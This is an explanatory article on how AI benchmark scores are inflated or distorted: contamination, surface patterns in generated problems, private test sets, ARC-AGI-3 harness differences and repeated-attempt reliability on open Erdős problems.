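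The significance test in *GSM-Symbolic* soon drew criticism. The paper used a one-sample t-test to check whether the 50 new scores differ from the original score, which the test treats as exact. But the original score comes from only 100 questions, so if a model got 90% of them right, the standard error is 3 points. The average of the 50 new scores looks far more precise, with a standard error of perhaps 0.4 points. A 2-point gap would then seem decisive under the one-sample test, even though it is well within the uncertainty of the original score. In 2025 Ivanova and colleagues proposed a test that treats both scores as uncertain. The *GSM-Symbolic* team replied that extensive statistical testing adds little to its main argument.

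The critics are right about small gaps, but their test may be too strict because it treats the two sets as unrelated, even though every new question is adapted from one of the original 100. Comparing each original question with its altered versions would remove much of the noise. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) makes this comparison with a mixed model, a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others. It also tests whether large numbers explain the gap, by estimating how much they lower each AI model's score and checking whether a difference between original and altered questions remains. For AI models with a significant gap, the study repeats the test with four other prompts, two of them based on code. The code prompts are useful because when a model writes a program and a computer runs it, multiplying 47 by 386 is no harder than multiplying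 6 by 12.

*GSM-Symbolic* became better known for adding irrelevant clauses to problems, which lowered scores by up to 65%. The choice of significance test can't explain a drop that large. It shows that the models of 2024 often used a number just because the problem mentioned it. Schoolchildren do this too, since teachers rarely include a number for no reason. Testing people on the same problems would show how much of the drop reflects a reasonable guess about how the problem is meant to be solved.

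Nwadike and colleagues warn that even a model that passes a template test may only be completing a familiar pattern. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument for having people write the problems, since all the variants of a template cover only a tiny part of the space of possible problems. But they also mention a template version of the harder MATH test, where results suggested that contamination had helped even the leading models of the time.

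### Familiar tasks under changed rules

The base-nine baker is an example of a counterfactual task, which keeps a familiar procedure but changes an assumption behind it. The best-known study of such tasks, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, 2023), covered eleven of them, including addition in other bases, Python programs that count list positions from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at adding two-digit numbers in base ten but much worse in base nine. On most tasks the models still did better than chance under the new rules, so they had learned part of a general procedure and a strong habit of applying it in the usual way.

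A low score could also mean that a model had not understood the new rule, so the study added a simple check for each task. For base nine, one can ask which number follows 18. The answer is 20, because base nine has no digit above 8. If a model gets this right but then adds wrongly, it is less likely to have misread the rule.

The remaining explanation is that base nine takes more effort. Most adults would also add more slowly and less accurately in it, and they would want pen and paper. The models of 2023 usually wrote short answers, while newer ones can write thousands of words converting each number and checking the result. A newer model might do much better because it has more test-time compute, even if its habits are the same. To check whether compute or a change in habits explains the improvement, a tester could set the same reasoning limit for both versions of the problem and record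 how much reasoning the model uses on each.

The 2023 tasks have also been online for years, so later models may have trained on them. Anyone repeating the experiment will need new rules, such as the redefined arithmetic of Senatorov and colleagues.

### Problems dated after training

Developers usually state when a model's training data ends. A contest held after that date supplies problems that people have already checked, and the human contestants' results can serve as a control for difficulty.

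LiveCodeBench, a programming test from 2024, records when each contest problem appeared. It found that a DeepSeek model did much worse on LeetCode problems published in or after September 2023 than on earlier ones. In 2025 MathArena, which tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place, found strong signs of contamination in scores on AIME 2024, an American school competition. But the leading models still did well on new and harder competitions, so they had real ability even though contamination had inflated their AIME 2024 scores.

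Problems selected by publication date do not stay fresh for long. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that the company, which ranks language models, added AIME 2025 to its combined index in August 2025 and removed it, along with LiveCodeBench, in January 2026. Even in that time, a developer can train a new model on the published answers. Using only problems published after a model's stated training cutoff doesn't entirely rule out prior exposure either, since later stages of training may use newer material and contest organisers sometimes reuse old ideas.

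It is harder to say whether the gaps have shrunk over the years, because researchers keep changing the test. GPT-4o's score did not change significantly on the 2024 templates, and the scores of that year's other leading models held steady on GSM1k. In 2026 GPT-5.5 also did as well on new problems as on published ones, though on a different kind of task. These results suggest that memorised test items have added little to the scores of leading models since 2024, at least on tasks those models can mostly solve. They don't show that the gaps have steadily shrunk, and the 2026 result was less reassuring than it first looked.

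### What a model can exploit in generated problems

The GPT-5.5 result comes from *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, October 2026), a case study of CLADDER, a problem generator released in 2023 that writes yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Clarke and colleagues used it to produce 9,866 new questions. GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% of them correctly, compared with 94.1% to 95.2% on the four sets of questions already online. By the standard used for GSM1k, this shows no sign that the model had memorised the published questions.

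But the new questions follow the same pattern. An invented example in CLADDER's style might describe how age, a treatment and recovery affect one another, state that 40% of untreated people and 65% of treated people recover, and ask whether the treatment increases the chance of recovery. A careful reasoner has to consider whether age explains the difference, for instance because younger people get the treatment more often. In CLADDER, one can nearly always get the right answer without this step, by comparing the first two percentages and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease.

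To test how far such patterns go, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many small decision trees. They gave it only surface features of each question, such as its length, the first two percentages, and whether it contained words like "increase". After training on some of the generated questions, it answered 87% of the others correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.4% without reasoning and 93.5% with it. Four small language models also learned the patterns. They began between 52% and 64% and passed 80% after training on 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000.

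Clarke and colleagues then removed information from the questions:

- Without the background and the description of what causes what, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.
- Without some or all of the percentages, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% that guessing would give.
- Removing "hard" from "hard-working" in one question took GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong over 100 runs.

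They conclude that the models have most likely seen CLADDER data in training and learned its patterns. The evidence is convincing for this benchmark. A right answer doesn't prove causal reasoning if the question can be answered without its causal description.

It is weaker evidence about what the models are doing. Clarke and colleagues expected accuracy to fall to 50% without the percentages, but a model can use general knowledge to guess the direction of an effect in a familiar story, such as one about smoking and lung disease. Their results also cover a type of question, called collider bias, where the right answer depends only on whether the question asks if one thing does or does not affect another. The random forest gets all of these right, while GPT-5.2 with reasoning gets 58.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning gets 69.7%. If these models had absorbed the generator's patterns in training,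 they should have learned this one, which is about the easiest there is.

A second test, CounterBench, is equally hard to interpret. It is a set of similar questions from another team, and every commercial model scored close to 50% on it, including GPT-5.5 with reasoning. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that the ability doesn't carry over. However, the random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench after training only on CLADDER, so CounterBench apparently has surface patterns of its own. A strong model scoring near chance on yes-or-no questions is also strange. It could mean that the model can't do the task, or that something is wrong with the prompt or the answer key.

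The study's practical advice applies either way. Testers can keep the generator and its output private so that nobody can learn how the problems are made. If the generator is already public, they can train a simple model on its output and report that model's score next to the language model's. A language model's score of 85% looks impressive if guessing scores 50%, but much less so if a random forest trained on the generator's output scores 87%.

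### Problems that nobody has solved

Unsolved problems are the freshest kind, because a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody has published. This is true only if the problem is really unsolved, which can be difficult to establish, as OpenAI learned in October 2025.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many still open, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. That October, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions, and Weil deleted his post.

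GPT-5's search was still useful because it found solutions that mathematicians had missed. Old solutions may be in obscure papers that use different terms. But finding them is evidence of skill at searching the literature, whereas the announcement led people to think the model had produced new proofs. The model could also have reproduced an argument from such a paper in its training data and presented it as new, which would be harder to notice than a search that ends with a citation.

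Mathematicians now distinguish more carefully between results that AI finds in the literature and new proofs. Terence Tao maintains a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems that separates the two and notes when an earlier solution turns up afterwards. Some contributors also translate their proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This can confirm that a proof is correct, provided that someone has stated the problem faithfully, but not that it is new. People have to search the literature to check that, and they can always miss an earlier solution.

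Unsolved problems also lack the control that made GSM1k informative, because there is no older version to compare them with and nobody knows how hard they are. Strong mathematicians have failed to solve some of them for decades, but others are open mainly because few people have tried them, and solving one of those may take no more skill than a good exercise.

### How Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index

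Public rankings have begun to rely more on tests that developers can't see. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks into one score. In September 2026, the company announced version 4.2 and doubled the weight of private test material to 40%. Its stated reason was to prevent "gaming" by laboratories (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Later that month, version 4.3 added AutomationBench-AA, which tests models on office software and, according to the company, has a private test set. Its 5% weight raised the private share to 45%.

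Version 5 followed on 28 October. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, 60% of the weight now rests on private tests or withheld answers. The weights on the company's own page add up to the same figure:

| Test | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long business projects with many source files | 15% |
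| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge and the tendency to invent facts | 15% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source software | 15% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems with withheld solutions | 10% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Tasks across several office programs | 5% |

These tests do not all protect against the same thing. For CritPt, Artificial Analysis withholds only the solutions, so a developer could still work out answers to the questions and train on them. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions that mostly test recall. Keeping them secret prevents models from memorizing the answers in advance, but a high score isn't evidence of reasoning about new problems. AA-Briefcase's 91 tasks come from only four business scenarios, and the company publishes a sample set that shows developers what to train for. Commercial models receive the private questions whenever the company tests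 them, as with ARC Prize's semi-private games.

The rebuild widened the gap between the leader and the best open model, whose weights anyone can download, from 3 points under version 4.3 to 12 under version 5. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the new version and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Counting only models whose weights were already available, the gap was 26 points. IT之家 concludes that the private questions removed score inflation caused by developers optimising for public ones.

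That may explain part of the gap, but the details don't fit it well. The article singles out two tests on which Kimi trails most visibly, and neither belongs to the private 60%. Kimi scores 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of expert questions, where Opus 5.5 scores 68%, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where GPT-6 Astra scores 63%. If training on public questions had been raising the open models' scores, they should have looked best on these tests. Version 5 also replaced several older tests with harder ones, which alone could have widened the gap.

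The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, who republishes the index in a gallery of language models, warns that scores from different versions of the index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. To measure the effect of secrecy alone, Artificial Analysis would have to run public and private versions of the same test, matched for difficulty as GSM1k was with GSM8K.

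## How much of a score belongs to the model, and how much to the test set-up?

A score doesn't divide neatly between the model and the test set-up, because the same set-up can help one model much more than another. Using secret or freshly written problems doesn't remove this difficulty. In September 2026, ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra the same hidden games through two harnesses, and its best scores with the two were 37 points apart.

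A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next. Anything it can use from earlier in a game has to come with the new request, and the harness puts that request together. It controls at least five things that affect the score:

- Memory: whether the model gets back its private reasoning from earlier turns, only the replies it wrote, or neither.
- Long histories: what happens when the record of a game becomes too long for the model to read at once. The harness can cut off the oldest part or replace it with a summary, which developers call compaction.
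- Tools: whether the model can save files or write and run programs. ARC Prize leaves tools off unless the published settings mention them.
- Instructions: whether the prompt says only that there is a game to win, or also explains how to go about it.
- Effort and budget: how much the model reasons, how many moves it gets, and how much the tester spends. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's published runs cost more than that, so the cap is evidently not strict.

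### One turn under each harness

In the game s5i5, a player clicks on certain cells to lengthen, shorten or rotate coloured parts of the board. With the Standard harness, a turn goes roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the current board as text, along with the model's earlier replies. The prompt tells the model to win and to answer with an action, and adds that its "entire reply will be carried to the next turn".
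2. The model reasons in private. It might work out that its last click made the part with colour 14 longer, and also reject an idea about what ends the level.
3. The model writes a reply with an action and any notes it wants to keep. One of Astra's notes was "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)", which records the cells to click for three different changes.
4. The harness picks out the action and passes it to the game. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, a structured reply must contain exactly one action, and the harness asks again if the format is wrong.
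5. The game returns a new board, and the harness discards the private reasoning.

On the next turn, the model can look up how to lengthen colour 14 because it wrote that down. But it may waste time reconsidering the idea it had rejected, because it kept no record of that.

The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed for long conversations. The game and the available actions are the same, but the private reasoning, including the rejected idea, is kept after the fifth step and is available on the next turn. If the conversation gets too long, compaction summarises it.

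The way a harness shortens the record can matter within a single level. The official harness that OpenAI examined in July dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most about 42 boards. *ARC-AGI-3* mentions a level that takes around 50 actions, so even an efficient player could lose the record of that level's beginning before finishing it.

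### Astra's scores at every effort setting

ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness (costs are rounded to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
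| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores come from different rows. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points when both run at maximum effort and 45 when both run at high effort. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting. More effort usually made a run cheaper, perhaps because a model that has figured out a game finishes it in fewer moves and so sends fewer requests.

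ARC Prize also found that the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens. This comparison covers 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, and leaves out the many games it solved with only one. There would be 480 combinations in total if Astra played all 80 public and semi-private games at every setting.

The last row is the most surprising. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than its best result in the Standard harness. The technology site TNW concluded that the scaffolding "outperformed the reasoning dial outright" (*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). That is a fair description of the scores, but Astra may still have been reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't explain what "none" turns off, and a model can also reason in its visible replies.

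The row also makes it harder to tell what caused the gain. If "none" meant no private reasoning, the model had none to preserve, and something else, such as compaction, would have to explain most of the 61-point difference at that setting. ARC Prize changed both features together, so we can't tell from its results how much each contributed. Each score also comes from a single run, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column may be due to chance.

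### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had raised the issue in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI thought this was odd for a model that had finished a Pokémon game, so it looked through Sol's attempts. Sol spent a long time on each action and made little progress. It could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them.

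OpenAI then reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products, one that preserves the private reasoning and one that replaces the cut-off with compaction. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing about a sixth as many tokens. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, and it tested only public games. But ARC Prize's later runs with Astra showed the same kind of gain on hidden games, so the effect is real. OpenAI says both settings helped but gives only a combined score, so we can't tell from its test or ARC Prize's how much each setting contributed.

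### Why 99.9% and 7.8% are not comparable

On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI put the new model's 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The other two scores came from the official minimal harness. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra ran with two settings changed, but not that the older models ran without those changes. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had argued that Sol's score was too low because it ran without them.

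OpenAI's Ted Sanders, who co-wrote the July article, accepted the criticism on the forum Hacker News. He said the company had no score for Sol on the hidden games in the better harness, and guessed that it would be about 30%. Reducing Sol's 38.3% in the same proportion as its official scores on the two sets would give about 22%, so his guess may be a little high. With his figure, the four scores are:

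| Model | Standard harness | With preserved reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (Sanders's estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The misleading comparison changes both the model and the harness, which raises the score from 7.8% to 99.9%, a difference of 92 points. Changing the model first adds 55 points, and then changing the harness adds 37. In the other order, the harness adds 22 points and the model 70. Neither split is more correct, but both show that Astra is much better than Sol at these games, so TNW's headline, which credits the harness and "not the model", understates the model's contribution.

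TNW admits that its launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harnesses, and that a follow-up article described human parity on the same basis. Some of the press avoided this mistake. On launch day, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) led with Astra's lower score. The software developer Simon Willison gave both scores and their costs on his blog, and noted that Anthropic's Fable 5 had no published result to compare.

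The choice of effort setting also changed the headline figure. According to TNW, a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra 98.6%, which matches its run at maximum effort. The published page gives the 99.9% from the run at high effort, with a note that its scores are the best at any setting. TNW also reports that a Fortune investigation found OpenAI had altered five other figures after publication. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies say what they changed.

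### Which conditions are fair?

ARC Prize wants a minimal interface that is the same for every developer. It says the Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games using that harness. If each company used its own memory system, a difference in score could come from the memory systems rather than the models.

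OpenAI replies that the minimal harness puts its models at a disadvantage. The company trains and sells them to retain their private reasoning throughout a conversation, so the official test put them in a situation they hadn't been trained for and customers rarely encounter. OpenAI says a generic harness that discarded reasoning had caused a low score on a public benchmark before.

The human comparison supports OpenAI on this point. ARC Prize's policy is to give people and AI systems the same procedure as far as possible, and the human players could remember their reasoning from the previous move. The prompt printed in *ARC-AGI-3* tells the model that its reply will be carried over, but not that its private reasoning will be lost. But the human players had no scratch pad, so neither harness matches their conditions.

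François Chollet largely accepts OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that a developer offers to all its customers and didn't create for the test. He concedes that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies, but finds it acceptable if testers report the settings and costs. The Decoder also raises an unresolved complaint that ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, the official comparison between Sol and Opus 5 was less equal than it looked.

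The Standard harness measures how well models play when they have to rely on notes they write for themselves, and it is the one to use for ranking Astra against Opus 5. The Provider Adapter measures how well Astra plays with the features OpenAI offers customers. That result seems more relevant to the claim that Astra can learn unfamiliar games, because the system OpenAI sells doesn't lose its reasoning after each move. But it would be wrong to use it to claim a 70-point lead over Opus 5. Under its current policy, ARC Prize treats the two as separate results and promises to label them, although its dated list of scores still doesn't show which harness was used.

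### Help with one game and help with any game

Preserved reasoning would be as useful for repairing software as for playing s5i5, but other harnesses contain advice about the test itself. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes between help with particular public games and help with this type of game in general, such as built-in strategies for exploring a board. ARC Prize tries to keep both kinds of help off its official leaderboard.

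Its main evidence is the test with Duke University. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not been able to see. On a variant of a game called TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both with and without the harness.

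The TR87 result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the boards and give valid commands, so neither problem explains its 0% without the harness. The evidence that hand-made strategies don't transfer is weaker, because BP35 may have been too hard for Opus 4.6 with any kind of help. ARC Prize also treats TR87 as a game the harness was prepared for, although that game isn't one of the three named as targets.

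Two of ARC Prize's own entries on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* show how widely scores can range. A version of the agent harness OpenClaw with memory and code execution scored 5.2% on the public games in May 2026. ARC Prize also built as much human insight as it could into a demonstration harness, which scored 95.3%.

People don't always agree on which kind of help a harness gives. Soon after the test's release, the company Symbolica announced a result, and the forum user lairv, in *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, passed on the developers' claim that their harness wasn't specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to check the prompts, which they could do because Symbolica had published them.

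### What coding tools add

Even a general-purpose tool can change what the test measures. If a model can write a program that imitates the game, it can try thousands of moves there, none of which count toward ARC-AGI-3's efficiency score. ARC Prize saw Astra do this in PRO-LONG, a research harness that lets a model run code. In the maze game tu93, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, fight guards, predict patrols, and check its predictions against the real board. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no similar tools.

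In July 2026, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested which parts of such a harness matter. He compared four versions of an agent built on Codex, OpenAI's programming tool:

1. The first kept a written description of how the game works.
2. The second also had to keep a working program that imitates the game.
3. The third also received regular prompts to simplify that program.
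4. The fourth also received templates and a checker that replays past moves in the program and reports any difference from what really happened.

All four versions could run code and used the same surrounding software, which contained no strategies for solving games. Rodionov ran each version with two models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two effort settings. Each combination played all 25 public games once and carried nothing over from one game to the next.

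A better model or more effort raised the score of every version, often by more than the choice of version did. The fourth version always scored highest, sometimes narrowly, but used far more resources. Requiring a program did not always help, since with GPT-5.5 the first version beat the second at both effort settings. Rodionov acknowledges limits in the design: the fourth version added a checker and templates at the same time, and no version had the checker without the simplification prompts.

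Rodionov then tried Sol with the fourth version, and it completed every public level and scored about 99%. At maximum effort, Sol completed every level even with the first version, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Sol has therefore scored 13.3%, 38.3% and about 99% on the same 25 games, depending on the harness. Sol came out after the games did, so it may have trained on them, but that alone can't explain the differences in score, because its training was the same in all three tests. Rodionov claims only that his agent has saturated the public set, since he did not test it on hidden games.

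Some of the gain from an elaborate harness may also come from extra attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using harnesses that an AI system rewrites after seeing its own failures. They gave every method the same budget of five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. With no feedback from the benchmark's tests, the original harness averaged 68.2%. Rewriting it gave 67.4%, while making five attempts with the original and letting the model choose one gave 72.3%. On ARC-AGI-3, however, they found that rewriting the harness for each game scored 80% higher than revising attempts with a fixed harness. That gain came from help fitted to one game at a time, and the harnesses rewritten for Terminal-Bench carried over poorly to tasks outside the set used to improve them.

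### Near-perfect scores from vendors

Several companies that sell or publish agent software have announced scores close to 100%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Opus 5 with file and shell tools, and contrasts it with the model's official 30.16%. Its run covered 25 games, the same number as in the public set, while the official score comes from hidden games. The gap of almost 70 points therefore combines the effect of the tools with the effect of using different games.

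Strands Agents also describes its software as the minimal harness that developers use every day. The published code is less general than that description, because its method comes from PRO-LONG and it includes instructions for writing ARC-AGI-3 moves. According to the same article, an Nvidia harness reached 100% with Opus 5. Both figures are the companies' own claims.

The agent-software company Agno is more careful. Its *ARC-AGI Arcade* states that all its scores come from the public games, and that the runs that scored 100% used what the agent had learned in earlier runs. Those runs therefore don't measure what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure, which is how a player copes with a game it is seeing for the first time.

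A score on the public games can't be converted into an expected score on the hidden ones. ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the public games easier, but in its testing policy in November 2026 the foundation called them harder and expected systems to score higher on the semi-private set. Sol's official scores fit the account in *ARC-AGI-3*.

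## Does a demonstrated success repeat?

A single demonstration doesn't show whether an AI system would solve a problem every time or hardly ever, and neither does a truthful announcement that the system solved it. GPT-6 Astra solved one open mathematical problem on all six attempts and another on only one of three, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

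One success proves that the model's chance of solving the problem, under those conditions, is above zero, but it proves little else. If a model succeeds on its only attempt, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Selective reporting makes this worse. If a model has a 2% chance of solving each of 50 problems, it has a 64% chance of solving at least one. If the developer announces only the successes, outsiders don't see the failures.

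### Two ways to count attempts

Researchers summarise repeated attempts with two measures. The chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds is called pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is called pass^k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Testers don't know p. They make n attempts, count the c successes, and work out how a random selection of k of those attempts would turn out:

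pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose a model succeeds on 8 of 10 attempts, and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts. Every choice includes a success because only two attempts failed, so the estimate of pass@5 is 100%. Only 56 of the choices consist entirely of successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%. A company could advertise the same ten attempts as 100% (pass@5), 80% (the plain success rate) or 22% (pass^5).

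Both estimates are rough because there were so few attempts. One more success would have raised pass^5 from 22% to 50%. Using 80% as p in p^5 gives 33%, but this method gives too high an estimate on average, because overestimating p raises p^5 more than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

### The same average with different reliability

Two models can both average 50% on a test even if one always solves the same half of the tasks and the other solves each task half the time. The table adds a third, mixed model, which always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time.

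| Model | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Mixed | 50% | 66% | 34% |

Real models seem to be closest to the mixed case. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports repeated runs of GPT-5 on software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six runs per task, which is too few to show that a model will always succeed. A model with a 90% chance of success on a task would succeed in all six runs about half the time.

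A more recent figure comes from AA-AnalystAgent, an Artificial Analysis test that uses real spreadsheets and reports for tasks such as calculating what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts. This pass^5 score is stricter than the usual average. The model got at most four of the five attempts right on each remaining question, so its average accuracy is between 62.5% and 92.5%. A firm that wants to hand over such work needs the stricter number because it can't tell in advance which questions the model will sometimes get wrong.

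Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their measures of reliability include consistency between runs, but also whether an agent copes with small changes to its task and whether one can predict when it will fail.

### Two of 68 open problems

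Some of the most impressive single successes are in mathematics, but they are often announced without any record of the failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) calls such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". When OpenAI published ten new results in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how many, and suggests fixing a list of open problems in advance and counting every failure.

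FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI announced on 1 September, is a list of this kind. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still listed as open on his website, looking for ones whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Nobody had published a solution to any of the 68 by August. A model gets one attempt at each, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

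Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved problem 74, about infinite networks that are almost two-colourable, for $218, and proved problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software calculated its costs at Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra therefore had almost twice the intended budget, and in that run it also disproved problem 1, which Erdős had posed in 1931. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost as $405 and removed this success from the score, which would otherwise have been three. They note that the correction isn't perfect, because Astra paced its work by a display that overstated how much money was left.

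Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets and different settings. Over all attempts, including the benchmark run, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
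| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

"Two of 68" and "five of 68" are both accurate, but the first result cost about $20,000 and the second over $220,000. Astra also failed all 172 of its attempts at 56 of the other problems, but about three attempts per problem is too few to rule out a modest chance of success. Even with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem, Astra would fail three times in a row 30% of the time.

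Astra succeeded on 14 of 192 attempts, or 7%, at problems that it tried more than once. Few individual problems had a success rate near that average, and 10 of the 14 successes came from the two problems that it solved every time. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, which counts against the idea that it was repeating one lucky find.

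By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page. Epoch AI keeps these outside solutions separate from its scores. A low score under a $300 limit doesn't mean that a developer with more money or a newer model couldn't solve the remaining problems.

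### What the error bar covers

Two of 68 is 2.9%. The standard error of a success rate p measured on n problems is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), which here is 2.0 percentage points. Epoch AI's charts show one standard error on each side, so Astra's bar runs from 0.9% to 5.0%. A 95% interval is about twice as wide, and twice 2.0 would take the lower end below zero, which is impossible. Wilson's formula avoids this problem:

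(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, it gives an interval from 0.8% to 10%. If the 68 problems were a random sample from a large collection, Astra's success rate on the whole collection could plausibly be anywhere in that range.

This interval is too wide for predicting how many of these same 68 problems Astra would solve in a second run. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, always for less than $300, and never solved any other problem for less than $300. A second run under the same rules would therefore probably give the same score.

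The interval also leaves out some uncertainty, because it only allows for chance. Bloom didn't draw the problems at random. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, one of his favourite subjects, so one new idea might solve several. Some failures may also reflect the work of writing a proof in Lean. OpenAI's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had formalised. A model that found such an argument could easily use up its budget before finishing the Lean proof. Testing more problems would narrow the interval but wouldn't remove this obstacle.

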